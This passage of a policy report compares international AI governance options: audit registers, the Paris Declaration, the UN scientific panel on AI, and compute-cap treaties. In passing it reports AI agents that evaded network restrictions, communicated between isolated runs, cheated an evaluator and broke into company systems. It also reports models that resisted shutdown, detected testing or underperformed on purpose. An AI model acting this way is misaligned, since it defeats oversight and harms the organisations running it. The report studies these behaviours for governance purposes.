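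The aviation figures are weak evidence that audits work, because audits began only in 1999 and aircraft became far more reliable over those 75 years. The money-laundering figures are more relevant, because they show that governments will change their laws to protect access to foreign markets. But the paper concedes that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering itself has declined.

### Whether the leading AI states could ignore exclusion

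The threat of exclusion works best when the excluded country would lose more than the countries excluding it. According to figures reproduced in the paper, the United States and China received about 70 per cent of the private AI investment in the fifteen leading countries in 2022. If other countries banned their AI products, the United States and China would still have large home markets, while the countries imposing the ban would lose access to the most capable models. By contrast, an airport that bans an unsafe airline can usually find a safer one to fly the route.

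Trager and colleagues address this objection only indirectly. They expect leading states to join because these states want safe AI and continued access to global markets. They would also give those states more influence, perhaps by reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and the system would lose much of its force or collapse.

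This answer is reasonable for ordinary safety rules. A developer that earns half its revenue abroad has good reason to ask its government to join if the standards cost it only a few per cent of its revenue. The answer is much less convincing for a cap on capabilities, because a government that saw a more capable model as a military advantage would not judge the cap by lost sales. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its armed forces or intelligence services.

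Export controls could put more pressure on the leading states than import bans could. American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, so they would be severely affected if Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to supply an uncertified United States. But both countries rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to refuse.

Import bans would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, whereas airport staff can see which airline has landed. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

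### What an audit register would contain

Other governments would learn from certification by country whether a regulator was competent, but they would learn little about any particular model. An audit register would provide information about individual models by adding test results to the kind of basic entry that the Registration Convention requires for satellites.

An entry would have to identify the exact version of the model the auditor tested. A developer can do this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of model weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. The entry would also have to list the software tools the model could use during the test, because giving a model a web browser or a programming environment can make it more capable without changing its weights.

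The national regulator would open the entry before testing began, and the auditor would fill in the result. The developer could attach a reply but not edit the finding. The treaty body's staff would check the fingerprint and have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the tests. They would also need something like ICAO's mandatory information requests, so that a regulator could not ignore questions about an entry.

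The register would need a public section and a confidential one. The test questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train models to answer them. Auditors should also withhold any working instructions for an attack, along with the developer's trade secrets. ICAO shares the details of its safety concerns with all its members, but an AI body that did this would reveal one developer's weaknesses to its competitors' governments.

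Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA's treatment of secret intelligence as a model. The agency restricts intelligence to a few staff members who have signed non-disclosure agreements, and it punishes leaks. Governments can also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help but think the leading states would still withhold some information.

The table below shows a possible entry for Tern-3, the invented model that an American company trained in Norway. The auditor, test and results are invented too.

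| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tern-3, registration 2026-014A, with the fingerprint of the tested version | Everyone |
| Responsible states | United States (developer) and Norway (place of training) | Everyone |
| Auditor | Nordlys Evaluations, chosen by the Norwegian regulator and paid from a levy on developers | Everyone |
| Access | Full use of the model with its safeguards off; no access to training data | Everyone |
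| Test | Cyberattack suite, version 2.1: 200 tasks, one attempt each, programming tools allowed | Everyone, except for the tasks themselves |
| Result | 74 tasks solved, or 37 per cent, with a margin of error of 7 points | Everyone |
| Capability threshold | 50 per cent; the model is below it | Everyone |
| Dates | Entry opened 16 March 2026; result entered 10 April 2026 | Everyone |
| Valid until | 10 October 2026, or any change to the model or its tools | Everyone |
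| Annex | Records of the test and details of two unrepaired software flaws that the model found | The two regulators and named staff of the treaty body |

Unlike the model's registration, this entry contains information about what Tern-3 can do. It records that one auditor, under stated conditions, found the model below one threshold. Determining whether the model could help someone make a pathogen would require a separate test, recorded in a separate entry.

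### How a register could mislead

A developer could commission several audits and register only the best result. Suppose Tern-3's true ability is right at the threshold, so that each audit has an even chance of scoring it below the threshold and passing it. If the company pays for five independent audits, the chance that Tern-3 passes at least one is about 97 per cent. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they start. Norway's regulator likewise opens the Tern-3 entry before the test, so that everyone can see if a result is missing.

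Companies could also leave a whole model out of the register, even if the rules required an entry for every large training run, because other states might not know the model existed.

Two honest auditors can get very different results for the same model. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, an auditor who allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10 per cent, while one who allows ten independent attempts will record about 65 per cent. The register would have to include the test conditions and list results from different versions of a test separately. ICAO also has to deal with changing tests, and it issued a new edition of its audit questions in 2024 (ICAO, 2025).

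Results also go out of date. Suppose Tern-3's developer trains it further in June and gives it better tools, and the new version solves 112 of the 200 tasks, or 56 per cent, which is over the threshold. Anyone who looked up the April entry without checking the version would still think the model was safe on this measure. People could detect the extra training from the fingerprint only by comparing it with the version in use, so the developer would need a legal duty to report each change. Developers can update a model every few weeks, so regulators would have to decide which changes were important enough to require a new audit.

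### The repository promised in the Paris Declaration

Some governments and companies have already promised a limited version of such a register. On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, they signed the text that the French presidency published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government calls it a declaration, and the full text in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments:

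1. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
2. Everyone involved in AI will be accountable according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
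3. The signatories will share information about serious incidents and develop early-warning systems. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states as signatories on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A tenth, Sakana AI, is only on the Canadian list. Others can still join the declaration.

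Neither the United States nor China is on either list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration therefore covers some leading American developers without the support of the government that could make them comply. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text as weak and for setting no shared limits on risk.

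The promised repository and an audit register would both put test results in a standard format, making them easier to compare. But the declaration says only that the repository "could" include test methods, risk assessments and results. It does not say who will run it, when it will open or who will check what goes in. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish, and nothing requires them to record an audit before they know the result, so a company could comply fully and still publish only the results that suited it.

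The signatories, at least, could fill these gaps without a treaty. They could agree to open an entry at the start of every evaluation, identify the version tested and set an expiry date. They could also keep a section of the register that only regulators can see, which the declaration does not mention.

The declaration gives a supporting role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which it suggests could make testing methods and results easier to compare across countries. Nine countries and the European Union set up this network of government AI institutes in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States is a founding member, so its government evaluators could help develop common tests even though it has not signed the declaration. China is not a member. The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would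 go further and give such institutes the power to halt development after an audit.

### The telecommunication union's AI standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates satellite frequencies, is already writing standards for AI. Its Radio Regulations are binding, but its technical recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into national law. Much of its AI work concerns its traditional field. Its submission to a UN commission mentions using machine learning to predict how radio waves travel and generative AI to make broadcasts (ITU, 2025). The union also holds annual summits on AI standards with the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

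One ITU recommendation, F.748.44, comes closer to measuring capabilities. The ITU adopted it in March 2025, and its supporters describe it as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported from the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva that an international group was turning the standard into a shared testing system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, is leading the work.

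A common benchmark would help make test results comparable, but it would not limit what anyone could build. Whoever writes the benchmark also decides which abilities are measured. American and European governments might hesitate to rely on a system led by a Chinese state institute, and China might distrust tests from a network it does not belong to.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil argues that a single AI agency could not deal with the very different problems that AI raises in different fields, and he would prefer the UN to build on existing bodies such as ICAO. This is a good argument for leaving AI in aircraft to ICAO and AI in telephone networks to the ITU. It does not settle who should oversee a frontier model that can be used in both, and no existing body has a mandate to limit such a model's capabilities.

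At the July summit, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, considered truly binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. He said this left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that follow a product wherever people use it. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the union's standardisation bureau, thought technical standards were the most practical place for governments to start cooperating.

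The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would fit that political climate better than a treaty. Countries could enact it through their own trade laws, and the paper suggests that a small group could start the scheme and admit others later. The Paris signatories could be that group, but they would first have to agree on minimum standards, and most of the AI they would certify comes from a country that has not signed.

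## Expert review: the UN scientific panel on AI and the climate panel

An entry in an audit register would show how one model did on one test. To set a capability threshold, governments also need to know how fast AI abilities are growing, how reliable the tests are and which dangers the evidence supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides such assessments for climate change. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose, but governments have much less say over its reports than over the IPCC's.

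### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses research that other scientists have published and does none of its own. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Member governments agree on the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. For the sixth assessment, the bureau initially chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominees.

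The climate panel's draft reports go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Authors must answer the comments on the first two drafts in writing, and review editors check that they have. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments. Authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

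Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line. In 2014, delegates reviewing a summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, because the groupings might have affected negotiations over who should cut most. The analysis stayed in the full report, which fewer politicians read.

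This process gives governments a stake in the findings, but it is slow. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from an Oxford University and Carnegie Endowment workshop, put the full cycle at five to seven years. They also mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Belfield estimates that a new generation of frontier models arrives every one to two years. At that rate, at least three would appear during a six-year assessment.

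### Reviews of states' own climate reports

The climate treaties also use experts to check the emissions each government reports. These experts work in teams under the UN climate convention, separately from the IPCC. Governments nominate specialists to a roster, and the convention's secretariat picks a team for each review, excluding anyone from the country under review. The team checks whether the government used the agreed methods and whether its figures are complete.

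Under the Kyoto Protocol, if a review team found a problem that the government did not fix, the case could go to a compliance committee. In April 2008 the committee found that Greece did not have an adequate system for calculating its emissions, and suspended the country from Kyoto's emissions trading. Greece fixed the system and regained its right to trade that November.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the reviews gentler. They must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and the teams may not judge whether a country's target is adequate. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a team could check whether Norway's regulator had used the agreed method to test Tern-3, the invented model in the earlier examples. The team could not judge whether Norway should have allowed anyone to train the model.

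### Whether either kind of review changes policy

Governments signed the climate convention two years after the IPCC's first assessment and the Kyoto Protocol two years after its second. The timing suggests that the assessments had some influence but does not prove it, since the same public concern that led to them also pushed governments to negotiate.

The IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C is better evidence. After it came out, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target. They drew on the report and recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in 2019. But the parties to the Paris Agreement had asked for the 2018 report, so some of its readers were already willing to act. The IPCC estimates that the world's greenhouse gas emissions were 54 per cent higher in 2019 than in 1990, the year of its first assessment. They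 might have been higher without the IPCC, though nobody can measure by how much.

Similarly, Pouget and colleagues consider shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on problems such as climate change, but not a guarantee of cooperation.

Greece's case shows that a review can change how a government counts its emissions when the government has something to lose. It does not show that reviews reduce emissions, because the dispute was about the counting. Canada, which was going to miss its Kyoto target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol. A government could likewise leave an AI treaty if a developer in its country had exceeded a cap on capabilities.

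### The UN panel's mandate and appointment

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

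The panel must produce a report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Its mandate also excludes military AI, but this exclusion is hard to apply to frontier models because a model that can break into a company's network can also be used against military networks.

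During the negotiations, states disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any such role for governments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Under a May 2025 draft, a committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members, with states nominating and electing half of the committee and the Secretary-General appointing the other half (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them.

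Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. The 40 come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The United States and China have two members each.

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the UN had gone well beyond its "mandate and competence" in creating the panel (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said her government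 would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine objected more narrowly to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions (Particle News' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*).

The majority vote let the panel start work despite American opposition, which would have blocked it under a strict consensus rule. But the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has rejected the panel's authority, and the panel cannot compel American companies to give it data.

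### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report's most relevant finding for a treaty on capabilities is that AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

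Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or score lower than it could. Some developers restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but each company defines its own threshold and nobody outside the company checks it by a standard method. A treaty that relied on the companies' current tests would therefore have a weak basis.

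The panel reported that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel expects the risk of losing control to grow as developers give more freedom to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability.

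The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Its own report illustrates the problem. The report cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time for its largely software tasks at about 3.6 months.

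The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Unlike an IPCC summary, it did not need government approval, which helps explain how the panel finished it so quickly.

### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. It concerned an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief. The known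 damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal data, Scientific American reported.

The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents. It did not carry out its own inspection and has no power to demand records, so when an incident happens inside a company, the panel depends on what the company will show to outsiders.

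It defined loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. A cap on capabilities would address only the second of these conditions. States could also reduce the risk by regulating how developers train agents and how securely they contain them.

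The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because the fact that people stopped these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is less cautious and describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one incident.

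Press coverage added certainty that the panel had avoided. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, described the brief as a warning of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophe, but the panel gave no estimate of the likelihood that would support the word "slight". The IPCC's fixed terms for probability would not have solved this problem, because experts on AI disagree too much to agree on one.

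The brief reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but made no recommendations. It pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports internationally, which states could do without agreeing on any limit on AI capabilities.

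### Disputes over independence and emphasis

The panel's independence has been disputed since its first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had claimed to be independent without showing how it protected its independence. The panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It omits the amount and conditions of each donation and contains no declarations of the members' own interests. The critics stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

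They also object to the report's method. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report says little about where the 40 members disagreed. It warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet uses much evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It also does not explain why it gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use.

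Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, minutes and members' interests, and to set out competing views where members disagree. They also propose a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when a member must step aside. Donors would pay into a common fund, and a firewall would separate the scientists from their secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. Other scientific bodies already do some of this. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential disclosures.

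The panel has answered part of this criticism. According to its September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings do not need UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary. This answer does not cover the missing information about money and members' interests, which the panel could publish without a change to its mandate.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, raised a different objection to the September brief. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak barriers against illegitimate ones. In their view, the panel treated a company's failure as a mysterious property of the technology. They would rely on corporate liability, which justifies action without any contested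 claim about catastrophe. They also criticise the panel for describing agents as if they had motives, for example by writing that some "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group.

The panel had anticipated some of this criticism. The brief notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, although the critics find that later passages ignore this note. The brief also discusses liability but warns that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to pay. The press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI could have contained its agents badly and the agents could still have behaved in ways that better containment would not always stop.

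Members of the panel have warned against exaggeration. At the brief's launch, a journalist asked about a former Anthropic employee's statement that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa said that people had for too long treated AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing to worry about. Bengio asked for a distinction between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

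These warnings make it harder to dismiss the panel as alarmist. Barral's employer has a stake in how governments regulate AI, however, so her role on the panel also shows why the critics want full declarations of interest. Her remark may be entirely sound, but readers should know about that stake when they read it.

### The Oxford and Carnegie designs

Before the UN settled on the panel's design, researchers proposed ways to give governments a role without letting them control the science. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI governance institute, suggested two separate bodies. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to government or industry would write an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and the report.

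The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. If all 40 states voted, a change would need 27 votes, so a single government could not delete a finding, but it could add a footnote to any passage it disagreed with. The council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states acting together could delay the report. This would do limited damage because four working groups would publish their own drafts before the council saw the annual report.

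One of those groups would cover capabilities and risks and could propose capability thresholds, which the UN panel is not tasked with doing. A proposed threshold would not bind anyone, but it would give treaty negotiators a starting point that no single company or government had written.

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and it would be hosted by a body such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes. The two groups could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but the annual report would not have to wait for the UN's.

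They warned against a scientist-led process inside the UN, which might weaken the content on risk without winning the support that comes from involving governments. The UN chose something close to that. The content on risk has not been weakened so far, since critics complain that the panel gives catastrophic risk too much attention. The warning about support looks more accurate, given the American vote. But involving governments might not have won American support either, since the United States had a seat in the IPCC and President Trump still ordered its withdrawal in January 2026.

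The second report that Pouget and colleagues wanted already exists in the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU, and published the first full edition in January 2025. The latest edition followed in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, whereas the UN report also deals with subjects like education, farming and the world's languages. For the first edition, governments nominated advisers who could comment and record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. Ireland's adviser recorded an objection that the interim version was too negative.

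Both reports warn that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. This agreement is less independent than it appears, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His double role makes the two easier to coordinate, but governments that distrust one report will probably distrust the other.

### From an expert finding to a duty to meet

At present a government can read the UN panel's findings and do nothing. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for discussion, and no state has to respond. A treaty could change this by obliging its parties to meet whenever experts find that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It might work as follows:

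1. The treaty lists the tests and thresholds, and a regulator must report any result that reaches one.
2. An expert committee has a second auditor repeat the test, and publishes its finding within two weeks.
3. If the committee confirms the result, the parties meet within 30 days.
4. Each government with authority over the developer explains what it will do, and the parties vote on any joint measure.

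In the earlier example, further training raised Tern-3's score on a test of cyberattacks to 112 of 200 tasks, or 56 per cent, against a threshold of 50 per cent. With a margin of error of seven points, its true success rate could be between 49 and 63 per cent. It had probably crossed the threshold, but the experts would have needed a score of 114 tasks to be confident. The treaty would have to specify whether a probable crossing was enough. Otherwise, the committee would face an argument over two tasks when it urgently needed a decision.

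The World Health Organization has a comparable procedure. When a disease may threaten several countries, the director-general convenes an emergency committee of experts and hears their advice before deciding whether to declare an international emergency. The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether the outbreak qualified. The director-general declared an emergency a week later. The declaration led only to recommendations, and many governments ignored the advice against restricting travel.

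Governments might accept a duty to meet when they would refuse a cap, because they would give up no control over their companies. The duty would also stop a state from keeping an awkward subject off the agenda, and would force governments to explain their inaction in public. Officials could agree in advance on who attends and what evidence they see, which would save time in an emergency.

The strongest objection to giving scientific findings automatic consequences is that it could damage the expertise the system depends on. Governments would fight harder over who sat on the committee, and companies would have more reason to withhold evidence. Delegates' deletion of IPCC figures in 2014 shows how they treat scientific text that might affect a negotiation. A developer could also train its model to stay just under the threshold on the listed tests. False alarms would do harm too, since governments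 would take emergency meetings less seriously if earlier ones had been unnecessary.

A meeting may also achieve nothing. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's brief, with Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face due to speak. The UN had scheduled the meeting before the brief came out, so no formal duty was needed to convene it. By early December, no treaty limiting AI capabilities had followed.

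The rule for what happens if the parties cannot agree would matter more than the meeting itself. If the developer could continue until the parties adopted a measure by consensus, its own government could protect it by blocking consensus. The treaty could instead require a pause until a majority voted to lift it, much as a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead by default. But such a pause would limit capabilities, and governments that accepted the duty to meet because it was harmless would have reason to refuse a treaty that included it.

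States could try the weaker version without a treaty. The General Assembly could ask the panel to notify it of serious findings and promise to debate them within a month. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Tony Oweke, who helped to create the panel as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, expects a chance to revise its mandate in 2027 or 2028 and "potentially give it more teeth". He says any member can propose a resolution sooner. The United States could not veto a resolution in the Assembly, but the Assembly could neither make the United States attend the debate nor order an American developer to pause.

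## Treaties that would cap the computing power used to train AI

A compute cap would forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP, so governments would act before a dangerous model existed, whereas a duty to meet would leave them to decide what to do afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published one of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

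Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to learn how to make a superintelligence safe before they build one, and that an unsafe one would plausibly lead to human extinction. A government could sign their proposed agreement without being so pessimistic. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The agreement would halt the development of more capable general-purpose models, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing ones.

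### What the agreement would forbid

The agreement sets three limits on training and one on hardware. It measures hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger training runs need approval; smaller ones do not |
| Limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Larger runs are illegal |
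| Strict threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Larger runs are illegal |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Owners could keep running these models, but the limit on further training would prevent large improvements.

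For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's monitoring agency. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. A French company planning a modest model would therefore need permission from the American and Chinese governments, and the technical body would share information about the run with both.

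An Executive Council would oversee the technical body. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though it could admit others. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. If delay posed a security risk, the technical body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

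A serious weakness of this design is that a challenge inspection of a suspected site also needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use their own satellites and intelligence services too, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Those sources could provide grounds for suspicion, but an accused government could still keep inspectors from confirming or dispelling it.

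MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same compute limits but a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority could order an inspection of any party, and no member would have a veto. These rules would make the treaty easier to enforce against the United States and China, but would also make it harder to persuade them to accept it.

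### Why limits on clusters and training runs belong together

Suppose again that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed at 16-bit precision. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 per second, which gives these training times:

- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or 18 days, to reach the monitored threshold
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach the strict threshold

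Scher and colleagues estimate that the owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could pass the monitored threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to train a forbidden model. They assume that the chips use a faster 8-bit format and run at half their top speed. Under either set of assumptions, passing the threshold would take weeks at most, and training a forbidden model would take years.

Neither kind of limit would work alone. If governments capped training runs but left large clusters unmonitored, 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The agreement gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, so the run could be over before inspectors got in. Monitoring clusters without capping training would let inspectors know where the chips were but give them no grounds to stop the owner from training anything.

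An operator might also try to split a training run across several clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they could work together without losing speed. The agreement counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to notice the connection.

Large clusters are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect their electrical substations and waste heat. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary building. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident, but a company or government agency could easily afford them.

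The agreement gives states 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility, but its timetable for finding the clusters is longer. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for the seven-hour run if someone brought the chips together.

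New chips would be easier to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI. Inspectors would follow each chip to a declared data centre, much as in Belfield's chip register. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors in a declared facility would have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of an existing model. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables would permit ordinary use but not training. Inspectors could also rerun some of the operator's declared work. If they still could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

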